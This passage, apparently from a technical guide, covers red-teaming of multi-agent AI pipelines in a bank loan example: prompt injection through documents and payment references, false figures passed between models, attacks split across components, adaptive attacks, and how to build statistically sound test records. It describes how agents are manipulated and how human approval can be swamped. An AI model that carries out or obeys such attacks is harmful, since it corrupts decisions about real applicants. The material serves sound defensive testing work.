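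Newer models have not made such pipelines safe. Bappy and colleagues attacked a ten-agent pipeline running on models from 2025 and 2026, and every attack type succeeded more than 60% of the time. But their attackers could take over agents, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

A more serious problem is that the comparison favours the defences. Paul and Nandy rewrote attacks that failed against the agents' prompts until they worked better, but didn't change the attacks again when they added the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better.

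The study also has no attack type that specifically targets the compliance agent, where the regulatory duty is clearest, although two can target any agent. Wrong routing comes closest to a breach, because it can send work that needs a compliance check to the code agent, which has no compliance rules. But the study measured whether an agent exceeded its scope, so it doesn't show how often a report that broke the rules would have reached a reader.

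### What a signature can stop

The largest effect in the table is the 91% fall in attacks through messages after Paul and Nandy added signing. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't show that the content is clean. Since the attacker controls no agent, a poisoned message presumably comes from a genuine agent that has read poisoned content and passed it on. That agent signs the message as usual, so the signature is valid.

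The testers may have placed their messages in the channel between agents without a valid key. If so, signing would stop nearly all of those messages, and the 91% would measure protection against an intruder on the network, whom the study's description of the attacker excludes. The receiving agents could also have used the record of origin to reject messages based on untrusted content, but Paul and Nandy describe only a signature check.

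Their explanation covers three of the four attack types in the group, but not crowding out the receiver's instructions with a very long message. If that type had stayed at 28%, the group's average could not have fallen below 7%, yet they report 2.8%. The sanitizer limits message length, but the table shows no effect from it on this group.

An experiment by Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, shows that checking signatures does little to stop false claims from a legitimate sender. It used 712 false messages between agents, such as a claim that software tests had passed when they had failed. A receiver that checked only the sender's signature accepted 643 of them (90.3%). The signature check mainly caught forged and replayed messages. Ghosh's protocol, which requires evidence from a log that the sending agent can't write to, accepted 10, all based on genuine records that later events had made out of date.

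Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and a different mix of lies would give different percentages. But the main result follows from the fact that a signature verifies who sent a message, not whether it is true. A boundary with signed messages therefore needs two separate attacks, one with a forged message from an outsider and one with a harmful message that a genuine agent has signed.

### A selection procedure

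Working back from the harmful outcome, as with the missed stop line, also suits a legal duty. *Cascade*, a framework for finding chains of attacks, uses similar inputs. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, start with the pipeline as it is deployed, the attacker's goal and the attacker's capability. For a compliance-critical boundary, the procedure could be:

1. **List what crosses the boundary.** For each item, note its format, who originally supplied it and what the next component does with it.
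2. **Name the duty at stake.** If no failure here could breach a duty, the boundary can wait.
3. **State what each attacker can control.** Banerjee and colleagues distinguish remote attackers, who can only send in queries or files, from privileged attackers, who control a component or database, and from attackers with access to the hardware.
4. **Derive attack goals from the breach.** Ask what would have to cross the boundary for the breach to happen. The five properties in *Cascade* (confidentiality, integrity, safety, availability and authorisation) help to find goals beyond the obvious one.
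5. **Rank the goals by harm and reach.** Reach means how many decisions one attack can affect and how many people could carry it out.
6. **Add combinations** of weaknesses that the same attacker could use together.
7. **Adapt after each failure.** Find out which control stopped the attack, change the attack and try again until an agreed budget runs out.

For the six-agent pipeline, the breach might be the release of a report that breaks a rule. This can happen if the compliance agent wrongly approves the report, if it never receives the report, or if another agent changes the report after approval. Only the second route has its own type in the list of 14.

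Published success rates are a poor basis for the ranking in step 5. Paul and Nandy say that attacks on the orchestrator do the most damage per success, although these succeeded less often than attacks through tool results. Bappy and colleagues call instructions in retrieved content the most effective attack, but they report lower success rates for it than for their other three attack types. They also defined success differently for each type.

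### The boundary between extraction and scoring

In the invented loan pipeline, suppose the extraction model passes only two numbers, monthly income and monthly repayments, to the scoring model. No planted instruction can then reach the scoring model, so most of the 14 attack types don't apply at this boundary. The danger is a false number that looks normal. A sanitizer that checks the format and looks for instructions would let a false "1,200" through.

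False statements can be as effective as instructions. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) attacked shopping agents that use a payment protocol with signed records. In one attack, a product description included a false statement about stock or about how two products were related, but no instructions. The agent bought a more expensive item than it otherwise would have in 73.3% of cases. The signatures were valid and the purchase matched the shop's listing, so checking the signed records could not reveal the attack.

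The relevant duty is mainly the AI Act's requirement that the system withstand attempts to alter its results. An attack would matter if it led the bank to refuse someone who can afford the loan or lend to someone who can't.

To turn these outcomes into attack goals, the tester needs to know where the decision changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the bank refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 35% of income. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and repays €300 is at 10%. To cause a refusal, an attacker must add more than €750 in monthly repayments or make the monthly income appear to be below €857. Adding a false monthly repayment of €500 would corrupt the data without changing the decision.

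Another applicant earns €2,000 and repays €900, or 45% of income. To get the loan, this person must hide at least €200 of repayments or raise the apparent income to at least €2,572. The most informative attacks use figures just past these limits, because a check for implausible values may stop a false debt of €9,000 but let one of €760 through.

The table ranks four goals. The order is a judgement, and a bank with different suppliers or customers might change it.

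| Attack goal | Who could attempt it | Harm | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the extraction model report yearly income as monthly income | Someone who can alter the supplier's model or its instructions | Loans that people can't afford | Every application |
| Add a false debt of more than €750 a month | Anyone who knows the applicant's account number | Refusal of an eligible applicant | One applicant per attack, at a cost of one cent |
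| Hide a debt or raise the income | The applicant | A loan that the applicant can't afford | One application, but the applicant sees the decision and may try again |
| Change the figures between the two models | An intruder in the bank's network | Either of the above | Every application, but only after a break-in |

The tester can begin by assuming that the extraction model has failed, as in the separate tests of Copilot's controls, and enter the false figures directly. The scoring model will probably calculate correctly from these figures. This test shows whether any check between the models stops them. The tester then tries to produce the same figures from doctored documents and finally follows each attack to the loan decision.

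Research on credit scoring often omits the documents. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) describes attacks on scoring models trained on data from two online lending platforms, with limits on which entries an attacker could change. It calls these attacks stylised and recommends that future attacks respect the meaning of each entry and the lender's rules and verification. Tests that start with a document do this automatically, because they only produce figures that the extraction model can be made to report.

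Suppose the planted payment reference works, and to prevent wrong refusals the bank adds a rule that a debt counts only if money has left the account to repay it. The one-cent transfer was a payment into the account, so the attack now fails. In the next round, the tester looks for a reference that makes the model misread the amount of the applicant's genuine €300 repayment. If that works, the bank can compare each amount with the transaction record. The tester must also check how the new rules affect honest applications. Someone who repays a loan from another account would now seem to have no debt, so the bank could approve a loan they can't afford.

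### Attacks split across components

Testing one boundary at a time can miss an attack whose parts are harmless separately. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) put one part of such an attack in a user's request and the other in the hidden instructions of one agent from an outside supplier. The attack was meant to work only if the system sent the relevant piece of the request to that agent. They tested the system with neither part, each part alone, and both parts together.

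With both parts present, the attack succeeded on average 23% to 33% of the time across three layouts, depending on the model. Arif and colleagues then optimised where to place the parts and how strongly the first part steered the request towards the compromised agent, which raised the average to between 60% and 65%. After this optimisation, filters that inspected single messages detected far fewer of the attacks.

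Arif and colleagues say that attacks using only one part had a near-zero success rate, but in one layout the hidden instructions alone succeeded 50% of the time. The experiment used small models and a simplified rule for routing requests, and it counted an attack as successful when the agent produced a particular marker. It shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would harm users of a real product.

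The four conditions are a good template for other pipelines. Suppose the bank starts showing loan officers the statement line behind each debt, and they catch most false debts. An attacker might then also plant text that makes the drafted explanation say that the bank has confirmed the debt. This requires the pipeline to pass a description of each debt to the drafting model. A test with 100 eligible applicants in each condition might give these invented results:

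| Condition | Applicants refused |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2 |
| False debt only | 10 |
| Misleading explanation only | 3 |
| Both | 40 |

The false debt alone adds eight refusals to the baseline of two, and the misleading explanation alone adds one. With both, there are 40 refusals, 29 more than if the effects simply added up. Those 29 occur only because the explanation stops officers from catching the false debt. Testing the two attacks separately would make both weaknesses look minor.

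The number of combinations of weaknesses grows quickly, but the tester can rule many out. Two weaknesses matter together only if one attacker could use both and their effects can meet somewhere in the pipeline. This is easier to work out in a loan pipeline with a fixed route than in a system where an orchestrator chooses the route each time.

For the rest, the tester can use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. *TestifAI* (2026) explains the assumption behind this method, which is that most failures depend on only a few interacting factors. Suppose the tester wants to vary where the false data enters, what it changes, the type of file and what the officer sees. There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

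| Test | Entry point | False data | File | Officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment reference | Added debt | Photo | Score only |
| 2 | Payment reference | Hidden debt | PDF | Score only |
| 3 | Payment reference | Higher income | PDF | Source line |
| 4 | Payslip | Added debt | PDF | Source line |
| 5 | Payslip | Hidden debt | Photo | Source line |
| 6 | Payslip | Higher income | PDF | Score only |
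| 7 | Employer's letter | Added debt | PDF | Score only |
| 8 | Employer's letter | Hidden debt | PDF | Source line |
| 9 | Employer's letter | Higher income | Photo | Source line |

Software can generate such tables for larger problems. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs, including ACTS and PICT.

Covering arrays come from ordinary software testing, where nobody is deliberately looking for the rare combination that fails, as an attacker would. The nine tests would miss an attack in which a payslip hides a debt only if it is a PDF, because test 5 uses a photo. A language model's output also varies from run to run, so each test needs many attempts. The array is a sensible first pass. The tester can then try every combination of the settings that came closest to changing a decision.

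### Checking for gaps

A list of known failures is most useful after this analysis, as a check for anything the tester forgot. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) adds seven failure types to an earlier list. The additions are based on a year of attacks by Microsoft's own testers on deployed systems. Microsoft calls the list "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each type, the system's owner should ask whether it can occur, under what conditions, and whether a control would detect or prevent it.

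| Failure type | Could it affect the figures passed to the scoring model? |
|---|---|
| Compromised supplier component | Yes, if an update or altered instructions change how the extraction model reports income |
| Goal hijacking, where planted text that seems to fit the task redirects an agent | Yes, if text in a document changes what the extraction model counts as a debt |
| False claims of identity or permission between agents | Yes, if the scoring model accepts figures from any sender |
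| Visual attacks on agents that operate a screen | Not directly, but an uploaded document can also contain text that people can't see |
| Contamination of a long session | Yes, if the extraction model handles several documents or applicants in one session |
| Abuse of plugins and tool connections | Only if the extraction model uses outside tools |
| Disclosure of the system's design | Indirectly, if explanations of refusals help an attacker work out the limits |

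The check adds at least two tests to the earlier ranking. In one, testers put a doctored document early in a session and look for errors in the next applicant's figures. In the other, they measure how much an applicant could learn from repeated refusals. The bank may have to explain its refusals, so it should assume that attackers will learn something about its limits.

Microsoft also reports that bypassing human approval was the failure its testers exploited most consistently, for example by sending so many requests that people stopped reading them. It doesn't give counts. The 14 attack types for the six-agent pipeline include none against a human reviewer, so a bank that relied on that list alone could fail to test its loan officers.

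Microsoft's list also has a gap, because none of its seven new types clearly covers the main danger at this boundary, a false number that contains no instruction. A tester who relied on either list alone would probably spend too much time on planted instructions.

Records of ordinary errors are another source of attacks. Bappy and colleagues started with 836 errors that people had labelled in 147 recorded runs of agent systems. They selected the 452 that an attacker could provoke, that recurred at the same point and that spread to other parts of the system, and based four attack types on them. An existing scoring method had given all 147 runs full marks for security.

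The bank could do the same with its own corrections. If the extraction model sometimes reads "3.000" as €3, a tester can ask whether an outsider could cause that error on purpose. This method finds weaknesses specific to the system, but only those that have already caused a visible error, whereas lists of known attacks can include problems the bank has never had.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks needs few resources to run and gives comparable results before and after a change, but it can make a defence look much better than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompt-injection defences with both fixed attacks and adaptive ones, which another language model rewrote after seeing which attacks worked. One filter stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

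That filter did worst when the user let outside content decide what the agent should do. In those tasks, 54.2% of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. Ma and colleagues explain that the planted text didn't have to look like an instruction and could pass as ordinary data. The loan pipeline falls between these cases because the bank decides what to calculate but takes the figures from documents.

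Several defences that limit what an agent can do, such as CaMeL, resisted attacks much better, though some reduced how many harmless tasks the agent completed. The filter also cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half. Other comparisons show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, for the small model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

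The result of an adaptive test depends on who attacks and for how long. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents search for attacks and share notes on what they found. An attack succeeded if it made the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request, and a scenario counted as resisted only if every attempt failed.

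| Model running the attack | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios that Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

Judged by the first row alone, the model would have appeared fully resistant, so a resistance rate means little unless it is reported with the attacker's strength and number of attempts. The tests used harmless goals and ran without Google's defences outside the model, so the figures don't show how often a real product would cause harm. They also can't be compared directly with the rates for the six-agent pipeline, where each attempt counted separately.

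An adaptive test may find nothing because the attack failed to adapt. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker was supposed to learn from its successes, but it had none against most combinations of model and defence. The paper warns that such a run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A tester can guard against this by first running the attack with the defence switched off. If the attack fails then too, the test can't show whether the defence works.

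### Dividing the budget

Paul and Nandy chose breadth, making 50 attempts at each of 14 attack types. Fifty attempts are enough to find serious weaknesses but too few to confirm a strict limit. If all 50 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. To support the loan bank's limit of one changed outcome in 200 attempts with 95% confidence, a tester would need 598 attempts with no successes.

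With 1,400 attempts, for example, the tester could make 50 at each of 14 goals and use the other 700 on the goal with the worst combination of harm, reach and early results. The tester should use some of those 700 to adapt the attack and about 600 to measure the best version against the finished defence. The measurement must use new documents, because the defence would look too strong against the ones used to fix it. Even if all 600 attempts fail, the result supports the limit only for attacks of that kind, so a new way of planting false figures requires a new search. The bank can keep every attack that worked as a fixed set to rerun whenever it replaces a model. Rerunning the set takes little effort, and an old attack that starts working again is an early sign that the change has weakened the boundary.

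## What the test record for a boundary should contain

Testers who use up such a budget make hundreds of attempts, and many of their attacks fail. The bank needs a record that will still make sense to an inspector, or to an engineer who replaces a model a year later. The AI Act requires signed and dated test reports, and the draft biometric standard lists what a laboratory must report, but neither specifies a format for a boundary between two models.

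### What integration audits produce

Research on AI audits doesn't offer a common format either. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* and found 58 on audits that examine how AI components and systems work together. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

The documents measure 33 qualities in total, and each document measures about seven. Technical performance is the most common (69% of documents), followed by transparency (57%). The three qualities specific to integration are all rare: whether connected parts work together (10%), whether each part of a process has everything it needs (9%), and whether someone has clear authority over decisions (7%). Some audits also report a model's score as if it were the whole system's. One described as an audit of skin-cancer systems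 measured only how well the models classified pictures.

Of the documents, 53% produce numerical measurements and 34% produce a pass/fail or similar verdict. Only 19% produce an audit report or summary, and 3% (two documents) produce a standard or certificate. The last figure is low partly because the search excluded ISO and IEEE standards and ended in November 2024, before the AI Act's draft standards went out for comment.

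Davis and colleagues compare these audits with aerospace audits, which have to meet three conditions: the auditors are independent, they follow a standard, and they test at the level where the fault would occur. A system-level fault therefore needs a system-level test. Most of the 58 documents fail the first two conditions. Under the third, a test record showing that false figures reached the loan pipeline's scoring model is incomplete unless it also shows how they affected the loan decision.

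### A proposal from finance

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, apply a similar rule to pipelines built from several vendors' components. They want testers to attack a pipeline where data enters it and to judge the result at the final decision, as well as at each vendor's interface. The firm would also:

- name one person who is responsible for how the components work together
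- log the vendor's model and version for every output
- regularly sample the outputs of all the stages together
- list the data that must not cross each interface.

The last item covers failures in which every component works as specified. For example, a bank might use an outside language model to summarise suspicious payments, and send it only a transaction number and a risk score. If a later change adds the full payment description, the model may also receive an account number that someone typed into a memo field.

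Aldridge and Krawciw also want vendors to provide replay access, which lets the firm rerun a stage on the logged version with only one input changed. The firm doesn't need to see inside the model. In a simulated trading system, a monitor with replay access detected a change in behaviour after 7 periods, compared with 55 without it. Across a range of other settings, the monitor without replay took about three times as long on average.

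The simulation used artificial data and no attacker, so it doesn't show how many attacks replay would reveal. Replay is still useful for attack tests because the bank could change one payment reference and see whether the extracted debt changes, or test whether last year's attack works on this year's model.

### Describing the test

The record should first name the boundary, the data that crosses it and the duty that a failure would breach. Otherwise, someone could later mistake a test of the document reader for a test of the figures passed to the scoring model. The record should also give the version of each component, including its prompts, rules and thresholds, because changing any of these can change the result. Without versions, people might rely on a test of software that the bank no longer uses.

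The record should state what access the attacker is assumed to have, because a result for a stranger who can only send a bank transfer doesn't apply to an employee of the model's supplier. It should also state what access the testers had. They may have seen which check stopped each attempt, which would make their search more effective than a real attacker's.

Listing the attack scenarios that failed makes it harder to report only convenient results. It also gives the next testers a place to start, since an attack that failed against one model may work after that model is replaced.

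### Counting attempts and successes

The record should give attempts and successes as whole numbers and state what counts as one attempt. Developers often leave this out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined nine public documents on leading AI models and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. In the report on Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate from the report what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

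Suppose that all *n* attempts fail. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 598 | 0.50% |
| 949 | 0.32% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers. A result with no successes is therefore much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts has a 0.5% chance of finding nothing if the true rate is 1%, but a 59% chance if the true rate is 0.1%.

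A single success raises the bound considerably. One success in 600 attempts is a rate of 0.17%, but the upper bound is about 0.8%. With one success, the testers would need 947 attempts to support the loan bank's limit of one changed decision in 200. They should choose the number of attempts beforehand, because testers who keep adding attempts until the result looks acceptable will pass too many weak systems.

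These bounds are too low if attempts resemble each other. In the benchmark for CaMeL agents, each model faced 949 attacks, but they used only 97 user tasks, or about ten attacks per task. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 949 attempts then carry about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

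If no attempt succeeds, testers can't estimate the strength of the correlation from the results, so they have to assume a value and record it. Some software estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, which fails here because every sample is the same. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, points out that the resulting zero-width interval is not evidence of certainty.

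### An attacker with many tries

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try often. An attack with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *k* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If an attack works 0.5% of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 200 tries is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%.

Success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the other had one final try. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

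An average rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed across inputs. A rate of 0.5% could mean that every bank statement has a 0.5% chance of fooling the extraction model, or that one statement in 200 always fools it and the rest never do. In the first case, the chance that at least one of 200 tries with the same applicant's statement succeeds is 63%. In the second, the chance stays at 0.5% however many times the attack is repeated on that statement.

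Chouldechova and colleagues found such a difference in experiments with the old Llama 2 models. About 20% of single tries succeeded at all but the most random output settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the output became more random, because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

The record should give the number of successful attempts on each document as well as the total. *Cortex* uses such counts to estimate the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose two of ten attempts on one document succeeded. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of these contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

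Neither the upper bound nor the formula for repeated tries covers an attacker who adapts. The bound applies only to the attack the testers ran, on documents like theirs, and a new way of wording the payment reference could have a much higher success rate. The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise that chance.

Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts in it, because each attempt depends on the one before. *Cortex* uses the same rule. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first tester learned. By the formula for upper bounds, the success rate of such campaigns could still be as high as 95% after one failed campaign, and 45% after five.

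A failed campaign is better evidence that a system is acceptable if the testers are known to find weaknesses that exist. Suppose their campaigns succeed against 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If they instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, a failed campaign reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Measuring both rates would take many campaigns, so a bank may have to settle for showing that the attack works with the defence switched off.

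### What happens after the attack

The record should count false rejections separately for each relevant group of users. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated an update to a bank's fraud model that left the overall share of declined payments at 12.5%. The share of legitimate payments that the model declined rose from 11% to 25% in one group and fell to 5% in the other. A record of only the overall figure would not show this change.

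The system-level effect, here a changed loan decision, shows whether later components stop the error from affecting the outcome. The testers should also record whether anyone noticed the attack, because detection limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and the bank notices 10% of failed attempts and blocks the sender. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1), or just under 5%, compared with 63% for 200 unnoticed tries. This assumes the attacker can't start again from another account.

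The record should describe the remaining risk so that readers don't take "passed" to mean "safe". The person who ran the test should sign it, and a different person should sign to accept that risk. Fewer than half of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed use the word "auditor", and about two-thirds divide the work among several roles, often without making clear who is responsible for the result.

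### A completed record

The table shows a record for the boundary between the extraction model and the scoring model. All the results are invented. The bank has already added both checks against the planted payment reference, one for an outgoing payment and one for a matching amount.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Extraction model to scoring model. Monthly income and monthly repayments cross it |
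| Duty | Resilience to attacks that alter the system's results (AI Act, Article 15(5)) |
| Versions | Document reader 6.1, extraction model 4.2 with prompt 17, debt checks 1.3, scoring model 2.8. The bank refuses applicants whose repayments exceed 35% of income |
| Attacker's access | A stranger who knows the applicant's account number and can send transfers, but sees neither the figures nor the decision |
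| Testers' access | The extracted figures and the check that stopped each attempt |
| Limits set in advance | The attack changes at most 0.5% of decisions. The checks wrongly stop at most 1% of honest applications |
| Scenarios that failed | False debt in a one-cent transfer: 0 of 50 changed the decision (31 of 50 with the checks off). Instructions to the model in the reference: 0 of 50 |
| Best attack found | A reference that makes the model count a genuine repayment several times. One tester found it in a five-day adaptive campaign, which counts as one trial |
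| Attempts | 1,200, from 120 wordings of the best attack on 10 new statements each. All applicants earn €3,000 and repay €300 |
| Successes at the boundary | 18 (1.5%). The model counted the repayment two or three times |
| False figures entered directly | The checks stopped 46 of 50 false lists of debts. The other four lists repeated a genuine payment four times, and the bank refused the loan |
| System-level effect | No changed decisions in 1,200 attempts. Upper bound 0.25%, or 0.47% with an assumed correlation of 0.1 between attempts with the same wording |
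| False rejections | 4 of 1,000 honest applications (0.4%, upper bound 0.9%). Three of the four were among 50 applicants with joint accounts |
| Detection | None of the 18 false totals caused an alert |
| Remaining risk | The checks accept repeated payments. Counting one three times would lead the bank to refuse anyone who repays more than about 12% of income. The test did not cover intruders in the bank's network or the supplier's staff |
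| Retest | After any change to a listed version, rule or limit, after a relevant new attack becomes public, and at least every six months |
| Decision | No launch until the checks remove repeated payments and a new test includes applicants who repay 12% to 35% of income |
| Signed and dated | The head of testing, and the manager responsible for the connection between the two models |

The bank ran 1,200 attempts because 600 would have been enough only if they were independent. With ten attempts per wording and a correlation of 0.1, the upper bound for 600 unsuccessful attempts would have been about 0.9%, well above the limit.

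The manager is right not to launch, even though both headline figures meet the limits. Counting repayments three times never changed the decision in the test because the applicants had few debts. Their €300 became €900, or 30% of their income, which is still below the cut-off. An applicant who earns the same and repays €400 would appear to repay €1,200, or 40%, and the bank would refuse the loan. The joint accounts also need attention because the checks wrongly stopped 6% of those applications.

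### When a result expires

Mirto and colleagues propose linking each safety claim to the requirement, tests and monitoring that support it, so that the claim expires when one of these changes. In their example, a medical assistant may give advice about medicines only if its data is less than an hour old. If a tool changes the format of its data, the old tests no longer support the claim that the assistant follows this rule.

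Testing each change separately isn't enough. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. They switched on pairs of updates that were safe and useful individually. In three collections of test tasks, 22 of 157, 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 pairs led to unsafe behaviour. Another 18 failures appeared only when three updates were on together, although every pair among them was safe.

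For example, one update might add Bob to a group that can use the company's bank accounts, and another might add a new account to the agent's memory. Each may be harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. None of the updates came from an attacker. The failure rates depend heavily on how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs, so they aren't estimates of how often ordinary products fail.

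The number of combinations to check grows quickly. Three components with ten stored versions each produce 300 pairs and 1,000 triples of versions from different components, and one new version adds another 120 combinations. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that predicts which items could interact and checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and missed 3 of the 43 unsafe pairs.

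The loan pipeline is simpler because only one version of each component is in use at a time. The bank can cover the current combination by testing each change on the current pipeline. But if one team tests a new extraction prompt while another tests new debt checks, and both are released on the same day, the two changes can go live without being tested together. The bank should treat the joint release as a new trigger for testing, even if both teams have signed records.

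A supplier may also update its model without telling the bank. Logging the model version that produced each output would reveal this if the supplier reports versions honestly. Rerunning the fixed set of old attacks every week would provide a second check, although an update could create a weakness that none of those attacks exploits.

### Pass marks or reported rates

A bank needs a pass mark to decide whether to launch. The AI Act requires it to set the mark in advance, which keeps the bank from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the result. A pass mark is also easier for a manager to use than a table of rates and bounds.

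However, a bank can meet a pass mark by testing too little. If the true attack success rate is 1%, twice the loan bank's limit, a test with 50 attempts has a 61% chance of finding no successful attacks. With 598 attempts, the chance is 0.2%. The bank should therefore compare its limit with the upper bound on the success rate instead of the observed rate. It should also specify the attacker and the number of tries allowed.

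Many testers use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its errors can also distort the reported rate. Suppose an attack works 0.5% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The reported rate will average 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5%, or about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can also make two equally safe systems look different if it makes different errors on each. The loan bank can avoid this problem by comparing the figures and decisions with and without the attack instead of using a judge.

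Reported rates are more useful than a pass alone because another bank can apply its own limit to them. But even detailed totals may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. The bank should keep the input, output, versions and verdict for every attempt. It should then publish or share as much as it safely can, but keep the exact wording of attacks that still work confidential.

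### Whether end-to-end tests are enough

Some would argue that only the final decision matters, since a false figure that never changes a loan decision harms no applicant. The aerospace rule supports testing the final decision, and so do the unsafe pairs of updates, because each update in a pair would pass if tested separately.

The completed record shows how an end-to-end test can miss a serious weakness. None of the 1,200 attempts changed a decision, so a tester who recorded only decisions would have reported that the pipeline passed. The 18 false totals and the false lists entered directly revealed that repeated payments could get past the checks. The SearchLeak attack on Copilot showed the same limit of end-to-end testing.

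Mirto and colleagues still see a role, though a narrower one, for tests of components and interfaces, including deliberate faults in tool responses and in messages between agents. How much these tests can cover depends on the pipeline's design. In a pipeline with fixed stages, errors pass unnoticed from one stage to the next, but a tester knows where to look for them. If an agent chooses its route as it works, the same request can take a different path each time, so a tester can't list every message that might cross a boundary.

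The loan bank's boundary is easier to test because only two numbers reach the scoring model, so testers can cover it thoroughly by entering figures directly. A company with an orchestrator and many sub-agents would need to spend more of its budget on complete runs and record the route each attempt took.
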